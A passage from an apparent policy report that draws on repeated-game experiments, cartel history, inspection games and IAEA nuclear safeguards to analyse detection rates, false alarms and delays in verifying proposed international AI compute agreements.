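Noise seems to have made people more lenient. At a ratio of 4, players let a first defection pass 42% of the time when the computer never reversed a move, and 77% of the time when it reversed one in sixteen. Overall cooperation was about the same in both cases (78% and 82%), but it fell to 59% when the computer reversed one move in eight. Many players wrote afterwards that they had thought the first defection was an error.

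Lenient strategies also did well. With one move in eight reversed, there is a 23% chance in each round that at least one of two cooperating players appears to defect. A grim trigger would therefore end their cooperation after about four rounds on average. Waiting for two bad rounds in a row would extend this to about 22 rounds, and waiting for three to about 100. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each strategy would do against the mix of strategies the players used. At a ratio of 4, the best strategy in use was to defect once after two defections in a row and otherwise cooperate. It earned 29.7 points a game, compared with 24.0 for the grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. Constant defection earned the most only at a ratio of 1.5.

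FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, and that attempt succeeded.

### Was the leniency optimal?

The players did part of what the theory of noisy monitoring recommends. They waited for a second apparent defection before punishing, which reserved punishment for strong evidence. One apparent defection is seven times as likely from a player who meant to defect as from one who meant to cooperate. Two in a row are 49 times as likely from a player who meant to defect both times as from one who meant to cooperate both times.

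The punishment that followed was often too light to deter a calculating player. Suppose a player with a clean record deliberately defects once, at a ratio of 4. Allowing for reversed moves, the player gains 1.5 points on average. If the opponent waits for two defections in a row before punishing, the chance of punishment rises by only about 9 percentage points. The player loses 6 points in one round of punishment, so the expected loss, discounted for the chance that the game ends first, is about 0.4 points. If the opponent retaliated after every apparent defection, the expected loss would be about 3.9 points.

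A player could deter this by retaliating against only some single defections, for one round each time. At a ratio of 4, retaliating 38% of the time would be just enough. At 2.5 the figure is 61%, and at 2 it is 76%. The players actually defected after a first apparent defection 34%, 33% and 37% of the time, so they barely adjusted to the size of the benefit. (Some of those who let the first one pass punished harshly after the second or third, which these figures leave out.)

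Players could therefore gain by exploiting lenient opponents, for example by defecting in the first round and cooperating afterwards. The best cooperative strategy in use earned 5.3% less than the best exploitative one at a ratio of 2, but only 0.9% less at 2.5 and 0.2% less at 4. Hardly anyone used the exploitative strategies. Players typically took 1.3 seconds to make a decision, and a government that assigned analysts to the question would be more likely to find these strategies.

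Lenient rules can also be stable. At a ratio of 4, it is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate until two rounds in a row each contain a defection, and then to defect for good, but only if the error rate is between about 3% and 28%. Without errors, a player could defect once at no risk, but when errors are possible, an accidental defection in the next round could end cooperation permanently.

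### When the signal gets noisier

Fudenberg and colleagues' players could see who had apparently defected. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested a signal closer to Green and Porter's market price. After each round, both players saw a single number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. In theory, the best symmetric agreement is worth c − g/(L − 1), the same formula as for tests A and B. Here c is 1, g is 1/3, and L is the highest likelihood ratio the signal can reach. The payoffs below are scaled so that constant cooperation is worth 1 and constant defection 0.

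| Standard deviation of the signal | Highest likelihood ratio | Best payoff in theory | Payoff observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 1.65 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Payoffs fell as noise rose, but much less steeply than the theory predicts. The payoff of 0.47 at the highest finite noise level is weak evidence that monitoring was working. Students who changed partners after every round, and so had no reason to protect future cooperation with each other, earned 0.42, and the difference is not statistically significant. The result at medium noise is stronger evidence, since players earned well above both 0.42 and the theoretical maximum. Some of the excess may still come from people's general willingness to cooperate in such games.

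In all but one of the treatments where Aoyagi and Fréchette estimated strategies, the best-fitting rule was to cooperate if the latest signal was above a threshold and defect otherwise. Players set a lower threshold when the signal was noisier, which made them more lenient.

A weaker signal makes cheating harder to detect, so deterrence requires a stronger response to each alarm. People appear to respond less strongly, because a doubtful signal gives them less reason to be angry. This may be the most important difference between people's behavior and the theory. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared accurate signals with signals that were wrong 10% of the time. In a simple equilibrium of the game, a player's chance of cooperating should be 29 percentage points higher after a good signal than after a bad one if signals are accurate,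 and 37 points higher if they are noisy. The 2015 working version reports that players reacted more strongly to the accurate signals, and that Matsushima and Toyama found the same pattern in 2013.

### Public and private signals

The same experiment also tested private monitoring, under which cooperation is very difficult in theory. The 206 students at New York University cooperated in 46% of rounds with accurate signals, 58% with noisy public signals and 46% with noisy private signals. Only the difference between accurate and noisy public signals was statistically significant.

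Players adapted their strategies to the monitoring. The most common cooperative strategies were lenient under noisy monitoring, whether signals were public or private, but not under accurate monitoring. These strategies were less forgiving when signals were private than when they were public. Leniency probably prevented large losses, since a grim trigger with these noisy public signals would have earned only 37% as much as constant cooperation.

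Rival governments might do worse with private signals than these students did. After every game, the experimenters showed both players the full history of choices and signals, so players could learn how often a bad signal had been false. Intelligence agencies rarely get such feedback. The games also had only two players. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs that Aoyagi and colleagues describe, players changed partners every round within a small group and saw only what their own partners did. Cooperation broke down even in groups small enough that it was theoretically possible to sustain.

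### Late news and slow reactions

Researchers have studied delay less than noise, and the results are mixed. In 1999, Cason and Khan had groups contribute to a common fund and compared immediate reports of everyone's contributions with accurate but delayed ones. Aoyagi and Fréchette report that contributions did not differ significantly. But the games had a fixed end, and the threat of future punishment depends on an open-ended relationship. The experiment therefore does not show that the designers of an AI agreement could ignore a long observation lag.

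In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long players had to wait before they could change their behaviour. Two players repeatedly chose how much to produce and saw only a noisy market price. Reacting quickly helps people cooperate when their information is accurate, but this advantage disappeared with the noisy price. The finding is consistent with the theory that quick reactions tempt people to punish on too little evidence, although it is weaker than the theoretical result that cooperation becomes impossible.

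Explaining false signals afterwards may help sustain cooperation. Feinberg and Snyder occasionally showed players false payoffs, and in some games they told the players later. Players cooperated less in the games where they were never told. For an AI agreement, this suggests that investigating an alarm is worthwhile even after the parties have responded to it, because clearing an innocent operator could make it easier to resume cooperation.

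The researchers controlled the noise in all these experiments, so they can be fairly sure that it caused the differences in behaviour. But the experiments cannot reproduce the situation of two or three powerful states. The players usually earned between $14 and $48 for a session, knew exactly how often signals were wrong, and could start afresh with a new partner after a few minutes. Nobody could use a secret defection to build a lasting lead. With more at stake, people might think harder about whether an alarm is false, but they might also be less willing to risk ignoring a true one.

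### A railroad cartel's price wars

Cartels provide evidence from organisations with much more to lose. The best-studied example is the Joint Executive Committee, a group of three to five US railroads that fixed the price of carrying grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, when this was legal. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly records from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the cartel's prices switched between cooperation and price wars. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined what set off the wars and whether members cheated.

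The cartel's manager, Albert Fink, announced the official price each week and hired people to count the grain cars leaving Chicago. As Ellison explained in a 2022 lecture, the members therefore knew how much grain each of them carried, but not whether a rival was secretly offering discounts. If one railroad carried far more than usual, it might have been cheating, or more customers might have had grain to send to its port.

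Prices also fell for innocent reasons, such as competition from cargo ships when the ice on the Great Lakes melted. Porter separated these effects by estimating demand and prices together, and he inferred from the data which weeks belonged to price wars. A model with two pricing patterns fitted the 328 weeks far better than a model with one. Prices were about 70% higher in cooperative weeks than in otherwise similar price-war weeks, and price wars took up roughly a quarter of all weeks.

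This pattern fits Green and Porter's theory, but an agreement that kept failing and being renegotiated could also produce it, so Ellison looked at when the price wars began and how long they lasted. His estimates imply that periods of cooperation lasted about 38 weeks on average and price wars about 14. During cooperation, prices were close to those a monopolist would have charged.

The evidence on what triggered price wars is weaker. Wars were somewhat more likely to start after one railroad carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total demand was unexpectedly high. Both are signs that a railroad may have offered discounts. The effects were only marginally significant, and they were too small to deter cheating, because a railroad that cheated could gain a lot of business while raising the risk of a price war by only a few percentage points.

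Ellison offered two explanations. Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, so cheating was profitable, or he may have used a better trigger that the surviving data do not capture. The records contain only eight to 11 price wars, hardly enough to decide between these explanations statistically. Ellison also found periods when demand was suspiciously high for the official price, which suggests that some members cheated. In Green and Porter's model nobody ever cheats, so every alarm is false, but the real cartel probably had both true and false alarms.

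Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, found more support for the false-alarm explanation. They compared grain prices in New York with the prices traders had expected and concluded that unexpected price changes triggered the cartel's unstable periods. No railroad caused these shocks, but a sudden rise in the grain price might also have made cheating more tempting.

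The wars may have had as much to do with the members' finances as with their information. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railroads, which were deeply in debt, with a cartel of express companies that were all creditors. The express cartel had no breakdowns in the same period. In repeated-game terms, a firm that needs cash to pay its debts has a low discount factor, so future punishment deters it less. With only two cartels to compare, other differences between them could explain the result, but an AI company that depends on its next funding round might be in a similar position to the railroads.

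Imperfect deterrence was good enough for the railroads, which kept prices high about three-quarters of the time. Secret discounts took some business from the other members, who could recover once a price war had ended. An AI agreement with the same record might fail if a single undetected training run gave one side a lasting advantage.

### Monthly sales reports

The lysine producers switched from a target price to monthly sales reports and compensation, which let them settle a breach without a price war. This made the cartel more stable but did not make its members honest. According to the American Economic Association, lawyers for one member, Archer Daniels Midland, later boasted in court of its deceptive tactics towards its rivals, presenting them as proof that the company had never really been part of a cartel.

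The case doesn't show that the monthly delay itself helped. The producers also began to observe each company separately and to compensate one another, and either change could have made the cartel more stable without any delay.

Cartels of citric acid, lysine and vitamin producers also went to great lengths to share sales figures, and their members bought from one another to transfer profits, according to research by Harrington and Skrzypacz cited by Aoyagi and colleagues. The same paper also cites a review by Levenstein and Suslow, which found that trade associations and joint sales agencies help cartels by collecting and distributing information.

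Economists can study only the cartels they know about, mostly ones that were legal or that the authorities caught. The railroads could hire car counters openly, as the members of an AI treaty could hire inspectors. Illegal cartels have to hide their monitoring, and the lysine case is unusually well documented because an executive secretly recorded the meetings for the authorities. Cartels that keep written sales reports also leave more evidence. Formal monitoring may therefore be common among known cartels partly because it makes them easier to catch and study, not only because it helps them last.

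## Inspection games and nuclear safeguards

Parties to arms control agreements often leave monitoring to an inspectorate, whereas cartel members mostly had to watch one another. An inspectorate never has enough people to check everything, so it must choose where and when to look. Mathematicians began to study this choice in the 1960s. In an inspection game, a verifier with limited resources tries to deter an operator from breaking a rule, and the operator looks for the best chance to break it.

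*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces early work on inspection games to the wish to monitor arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1962 Melvin Dresher worked out how to spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. In 1966 Michael Maschler dropped the assumption that one side's gain is always the other's loss, and let the verifier announce its plan. Later work combined these games with the statistics of measurement error. Examples include a 1996 book by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty and the survey *Inspection games* by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002).

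### How often to inspect

Suppose an operator gains 1 from a violation that goes undetected and loses 4 if the verifier catches it. An inspection catches a violation 80% of the time. If the verifier inspects with probability p in each period, the operator's expected gain from a violation is

(1 − 0.8p) × 1 − 0.8p × 4 = 1 − 4p.

This is zero when p is 25%. Inspecting at random a quarter of the time is therefore enough to deter violations, even though four out of five would still go undetected.

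Now suppose that inspections also falsely accuse 5% of complying operators, who lose 4 just as a violator would. Complying then has an expected cost of 0.05p × 4 = 0.2p, so the verifier needs

1 − 4p ≤ −0.2p,

which means inspecting at least 26.3% of the time. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, derive the general form of this condition. The verifier has to inspect more because false accusations make honesty less rewarding. If inspections accused 40% of complying operators, it would have to inspect 42% of the time.

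At an inspection rate of 26.3% a month, an honest operator has about a 15% chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year. If investigations usually cleared honest operators, so that a false accusation reduced their payoff by 1 instead of 4, the required inspection rate would drop to 25.3%.

### Why it helps to announce the plan

The verifier has interests of its own. Suppose an inspection costs it 1, and a violation costs it 15 if undetected and 5 if caught. Leaving false accusations aside, the average payoffs are as follows, with the verifier's first:

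| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | −1, 0 | −8, −3 |
| Verifier doesn't inspect | 0, 0 | −15, 1 |

If the two sides choose at the same time, no pair of fixed choices is stable. A verifier that is sure of compliance saves money by not inspecting, and an operator that expects no inspection violates. In equilibrium, both randomise. The verifier inspects 25% of the time, which leaves the operator indifferent between complying and violating, and the operator violates 12.5% of the time, which leaves the verifier indifferent about inspecting. The verifier's average payoff is −1.875.

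The verifier does much better if it publicly commits to inspecting 25% of the time, or very slightly more. The operator then gains nothing from a violation and complies, which raises the verifier's payoff to −0.25. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that this works in any game with the same structure. The inspection rate is almost the same as it would be without a commitment, but in that case the operator has to violate occasionally, because the verifier would stop inspecting if violations never occurred.

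The operator learns the probability of an inspection but not the date. Maschler imagined using a roulette wheel to decide each time whether to inspect, with odds that both sides can check. The operator can't gain the same advantage by announcing its own strategy, because it has promised to comply and can hardly say how often it will cheat.

A fixed quota of inspections weakens the scheme if the operator can count the visits. Von Stengel shows that the operator complies while inspections remain and violates once they run out. Suppose the verifier has three inspections for 12 months, each certain to catch a violation committed that month, and the operator's payoffs are as before. By von Stengel's formulas, even the verifier's best plan has a 22% chance of using up the quota with at least a month left. With seven inspections, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

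Without a quota, the verifier could inspect with a 20% probability every month, which would deter violations all year and take an average of 2.4 inspections. But in about one year in five, it would need more than three inspections. An agreement that caps the number of inspections can therefore be weaker than one with no cap and fewer inspections on average.

### Why higher penalties may not reduce violations

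Suppose the parties raise the loss for a caught violator from 4 to 9. If the verifier has not committed to a plan, the operator still violates 12.5% of the time, because that is the rate at which an inspection is just worth its cost to the verifier, and the verifier's costs have not changed. The inspection rate falls instead, from 25% to 12.5%. Cutting the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5, however, would halve the violation rate.

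*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect in a model of AI training, where an AI auditor decides whether to check another AI system's answers. Stronger penalties for bad answers lead to less auditing, while the share of bad answers depends on the auditor's own rewards. Because systems that learn gradually may never settle into this equilibrium, Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training.

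The paradox disappears if the verifier commits to an inspection rate in advance. The operator then complies under either penalty, and the higher penalty lets the verifier make half as many visits. But a real inspectorate's funders may see years of compliance and cut its budget, which would undo the commitment.

### When the violator picks the moment

In these games it makes no difference whether the verifier catches a violation early or late. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes two ways to make timing matter. Either the damage grows with the time until detection, or the verifier must detect the violation within some critical time.

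For the first approach, suppose the verifier always inspects at the end of the year and has one more inspection before then. If it inspects at midyear, a violator can start just after an inspection and have six months before the next. Picking the date at random, with every day equally likely, does no better, because a violator that starts on 1 January still has six months on average. The verifier does best by drawing the date at random from the first 7.6 months of the year, with later dates somewhat more likely. The average time to detection is then at most 4.4 months, whenever the violation starts.

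This works only if the operator cannot tell when the inspection happens. An operator that can see the inspector can either start violating on 1 January or wait until the inspector has left. The times to detection under these two options always add up to 12 months, so at least one option must give the operator six months or more on average. A verifier that samples stored records or reads a remote meter has an advantage here over one that sends inspectors to the site.

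For the second approach, suppose that detection is useful only within three months. The year-end check covers violations that start in the last quarter, and the extra inspection can cover just one of the other three. If the verifier picks that quarter at random and the inspection is 80% reliable, the probability of catching a violation from those three quarters in time is about 27%, which is more than the 20% needed to deter in the first example. If the critical time were two months, the extra inspection would cover one of five periods, and the probability would fall to 16%, which is too low to deter.

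Avenhaus and Okada consider timely detection and false alarms together. In their model without a final date, the verifier wants to detect a violation early, while the violator wants to delay detection. Under suitable assumptions, the verifier can choose a test by its average time to a false alarm and its average time to detection, the same two measures statisticians use for cumulative-sum tests.

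### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with these choices. Its inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its system of checks goes by the name of safeguards. The agency's targets start from the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, including losses in manufacturing. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2001 gives these figures:

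| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in unused reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals follow the conversion times only roughly. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have the components ready about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline. But the conversion time excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb, and it applies only if the state has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA may also allow itself more time in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

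When inspectors check a random sample of containers, they choose a sample size that gives a set probability of detecting a diversion. The 2001 edition lists two levels, 90% and 20%, and the IAEA's 2022 edition adds a middle level of 50%. If a plant stored plutonium in 100 containers of 1 kg each, a state would have to empty eight to obtain a significant quantity. By the agency's formula, inspectors would need to check 26 containers for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, but only three for a 20% chance. At 20%, the risk would deter a state only if it stood to lose at least four times what it stood to gain, as in the first example. The real probability of detection can be lower, because a measurement may fail to reveal that material is missing.

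The 2001 edition gives a usual limit of 5% per test for the false alarm rate, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. The IAEA keeps the rate low to limit the number of discrepancies its staff have to investigate.

### Why large plants are harder to check

Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies, and the count should match the records exactly. They cannot count plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract it. There they have to compare measured amounts. The material unaccounted for is

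starting stock + additions − removals − final stock.

This is rarely zero even if nobody has taken anything, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and equipment. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% of the material. The error therefore grows with the plant, while the amount needed for a bomb stays at 8 kg. With a 5% false-alarm rate per annual balance, the chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg would be:

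| Plutonium handled per year | Standard error | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 270 kg | 2.7 kg | 91% |
| 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 20% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% |

The last row represents a facility about the size of Japan's Rokkasho plant. At that scale, the test would flag a state that had diverted enough material for a bomb only slightly more often than a state that had diverted none.

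More frequent balances have limited benefit. If the error were also 1% of each month's material, a monthly test would have a 33% chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg within one month. But 12 such tests a year would produce a 46% chance of at least one false alarm at a plant that had diverted nothing. If the verifier tightened the test to keep that chance at 5% a year, each test's chance of detecting the removal would fall to about 8%. Some errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, also repeat every month and do not average out.

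A document from the Japan Atomic Energy Commission acknowledges that measurement error at Rokkasho would hide the loss of a significant quantity, even with the latest instruments. Its plan therefore combines frequent accounting with seals, cameras, and monitoring equipment that lets inspectors confirm that the plant is running as the operator declared.

Compute accounting has the same weakness. If 1% of a 100,000-chip data centre's capacity were unaccounted for, that would be enough in about a month to reach the training ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. As data centres grow, a verifier would have to measure their use more precisely to keep detecting a run of the same size.

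### From a discrepancy to an accusation

The IAEA calls any inconsistency in the records a discrepancy, and first looks for an innocent explanation. Under the 2001 rules, a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more is a possible anomaly, meaning that it might result from diversion, and inspectors have to resolve it. A broken seal or a gap in a camera recording does not by itself show that anyone has removed material, so inspectors measure the material again to find out. Refusing access is also a possible anomaly, so a state can't avoid suspicion by keeping inspectors out.

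Large discrepancies can occur without any sign of diversion. In January 2003, Japanese government scientists reported that the Tokai reprocessing plant should have extracted 206 kg more plutonium since 1977 than the 6.9 tonnes it had recorded, a difference of about 26 significant quantities. In April, the government reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg and blamed a calculation error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

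The IAEA had inspected the plant since it opened and had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of liquid waste in the storage tanks. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the agency concluded the operators had measured the nuclear material incorrectly in the past and remained confident that nobody had diverted any. A rule that punished every gap above 8 kg would have penalised Japan for poor measurements.

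Waiting to resolve a discrepancy also carries risks. At a Japanese fuel plant, about 70 kg of plutonium had collected inside the sealed boxes where workers handled the powder. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, officials did not report the discrepancy until an American advocacy group got the figure from the IAEA and asked about it. *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2014) describes another case, in which Japan left 640 kg of unused plutonium fuel out of its public declarations for 2011 and 2012 because operators had loaded it into a reactor that never started up. Neither case involved a known diversion, but both show that large amounts can be missing from official totals for years.

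The most serious failure involved undeclared activity rather than measurement error. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme to enrich uranium while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared material. The agency had concentrated on whether declarations were correct and had done little to check whether they were complete. It began reforms in 1993 that led to a model agreement in 1997, which states can sign to give inspectors wider access. Inspectors can now visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal past work with nuclear material.

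### Three inspections or seven

How much uncertainty to accept is a political question as well as a statistical one. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors, though each visit would also be an opportunity to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as an article in the security-policy magazine War on the Rocks points out.

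The payoffs in the first example allow a rough estimate. If an inspection had an 80% chance of exposing a test, the verifier would have to visit a quarter of the suspicious tremors, so three visits a year would be enough for up to 12 tremors and seven for up to 28. These figures ignore the risk that the quota runs out early, which is greater with three visits than with seven. Either number could therefore be reasonable, depending on how many tremors the instruments left unexplained and how much each side thought a secret test was worth.

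The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

Seismologists later learned to rule out most earthquakes without a visit by comparing the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. Surface waves are usually stronger, relative to interior waves, in an earthquake than in an explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide monitoring network and no annual quota on inspections. A member can request an inspection of any suspicious event, and 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve it. The network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than one kiloton.

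As instruments improved, the argument over how much uncertainty to tolerate shifted to very small explosions. Doubts about whether anyone could detect them contributed to the US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has used its inspection procedure in a real dispute.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some parts of AI development resemble the nuclear case. Inspectors can count advanced chips much as they count fuel assemblies. Measuring the use of those chips over time is more like measuring plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because the verifier has to estimate the amount and compare it with a declaration. A secret data centre would be the counterpart to the Iraqi case.

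A major difference is that nuclear work leaves physical evidence long afterwards, while a computation leaves little trace unless someone records it at the time. Inspectors at Tokai could sample waste that had been in the tanks for years, and particles on a wall can reveal work that finished long ago. Mittelsteadt (2021) noted in *AI Verification*, an early report on AI arms control that concentrated on military systems such as drones, that AI runs invisibly and has no standard set of ingredients. With the right records, however, a verifier can re-run part of a computation, whereas nuclear inspectors cannot repeat a year of reprocessing to find out where the plutonium went.

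Setting a deadline for detection is also harder for AI than for plutonium. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze's standard that a verifier should detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. For plutonium, the IAEA can derive a deadline from chemistry and engineering, and its conversion times were the same in 2022 as in 2001. An AI deadline would need regular revision, since the response window in Gan's model shrinks as each side adds chips. The AI counterpart of the significant quantity also changes. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in 20 years, but better algorithms may let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute than the agreed limit.

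Secrecy was a problem in 1963 and may be a bigger one for AI. The *War on the Rocks* article contrasts missile silos, which are easy to recognise and have no other use, with biotechnology, where the same vessel can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. AI data centres fall between the two. They are easy to recognise, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies, so an inspector looking for a forbidden training run could learn much about permitted work.

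In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had managed. The preparation would include developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a first, incomplete verification system that governments could quickly extend if they found the political will.

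Baker had no counterpart to the IAEA's tables of measurement error. Power-monitoring and re-run experiments in 2025 and 2026 have since provided some first figures on how well such checks work. Most of these figures come from small numbers of chips or from simulations, whereas the IAEA bases its figures on operating experience at real plants.

The *War on the Rocks* article also warns that a verifier can use AI to extract secrets from the same data it uses to find violations. Nuclear inspections did not pose this problem to the same degree. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Stored data could reveal more as analysis improves, so a state deciding what to share today has to guess what its rival's future systems could learn from it. The article proposes that the inspected party should be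 able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. It is not yet clear whether engineers can build such a system for frontier data centres.

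## Proposed AI regimes

Nuclear inspectors work to published targets for detection, false alarms and delay, but no AI agreement has such targets yet. Researchers who design AI regimes have written much more about instruments than about how often those instruments would be wrong, how late the evidence would arrive, or what should follow an alarm. Their proposals still contain enough detail to answer all three questions roughly.

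### The easiest way to cheat

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks: that declared jobs are what the operator says they are, that those jobs obey the rules, that known data centres run no large undeclared jobs, and that there are no secret data centres. A violator needs to get past only one and will presumably choose the weakest, so a regime's detection probability is roughly that of its weakest check. If the checks had detection probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85% and 40%, the regime would catch about 40% of violators, and better sensors for the first three checks would not help.

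This is why Baker and colleagues want several layers of verification. They propose six, three technical and three that rely on people. Each is a family of methods that could in principle cover all four tasks by itself. If a whistleblower programme had an independent 50% chance of exposing a secret data centre, adding it to the 40% check would raise the chance of detection to 70%. Harack and colleagues similarly calculate that a violator with a 20% chance of evading one mechanism and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both, as long as the mechanisms' weaknesses are unrelated.

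An operator could also split a violation across several routes, such as a little unexplained computing in known data centres and a little more in a secret one. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each task at half the amount that matters overall.

Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if it monitors 80% of a state's chips perfectly and the other 20% not at all. They leave the answer to politicians, but the gap would be serious for a limit on the size of training runs. In a state with 100,000 chips, the 20,000 unmonitored ones could perform 10^24 operations in about a day and a half if each ran at 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

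Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect secret data centres to be hard to find, so they would track chips from the factory onwards. They also warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor clusters of only about 5,000 chips. Most of the mechanisms they review need years of development. Until then, they argue, inspectors with physical access can often replace the missing technology by counting chips and installing cameras.

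One of the more promising proposals is to restrict what chips can do instead of measuring what they are doing. Inspectors would check that chips were in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. If the restriction worked, it would prevent prohibited training runs, so the verifier would not need to detect them quickly.

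### When an honest operator can't account for its chips

In known data centres, the accuracy of compute accounting depends heavily on what share of their theoretical maximum operations the chips perform. Baker and colleagues report that this share can be anywhere from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. About 50% is common in training.

Their simplest method assumes that the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently:

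chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed efficiency).

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and the verifier assumes they run at 50% of that peak. An honest operator that reaches only 40% can account for only 80% of its chip-hours, so it appears to be running a secret job on 2,000 chips. If the verifier assumes 40% instead, the honest operator passes. But an operator that actually reaches 50% could finish its declared work in 80% of the time and use the rest for about 2.6 × 10^24 secret operations a month, more than twice the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

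Baker and colleagues prefer the high estimate, which protects against missed violations but makes false alarms more likely. To reduce false alarms, they suggest using an efficiency that operators can achieve in practice and helping less skilled operators reach it. This help would transfer some technology to a rival, but they think the possible gains are limited.

The second method estimates the total number of operations from power use and compares it with the declared number. However, chips often repeat calculations during training because this can be faster than retrieving stored results. If repeats added a third to the declared number, a quarter of the measured operations would appear to be undeclared. The verifier could cap the number of repeats, but a strict cap would make training considerably less efficient. The third method counts a chip-hour as explained only if the chip's power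 use or data traffic matches the declared job, so the sensors' error rates carry over to it.

### Reports from the companies

Enforcing a cap on capability research requires knowing whether a job was meant to make models more capable, which sensors can't show. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes getting this information from companies' own records. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, chip type, time and user, and where relevant the model and data. For work done for customers, the log would also record whether the output was later used in training.

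The company would convert its various chips into a common unit, estimate how much capacity stood idle, and sort the jobs with a mixture of AI and human review. Work that improves capabilities would count as capability research even if it also made models safer. The company could then publish the shares every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not pacing, the shares are:

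| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers, with output later used in training | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

With pacing, the capability share in the example falls from 66% (the first two rows) to 20%, and the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

A third-party auditor would check each report. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, with each draw made at random and each project's probability of selection proportional to its compute. If 10% of the compute in that class were mislabelled, there would be a 96% chance of finding at least one mislabelled project in 30 draws. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. Both figures assume that a reader could recognise a mislabelled project from the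 company's description.

Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong incentive to get around it. They worry most about computing done outside the company and capability research labeled as something else. Companies could do either without lying outright, so Dean and Larsen want them to state explicitly that they do neither. They also want companies to publish the reports through a channel with penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures, partly because executives would then have good reason to check the figures themselves.

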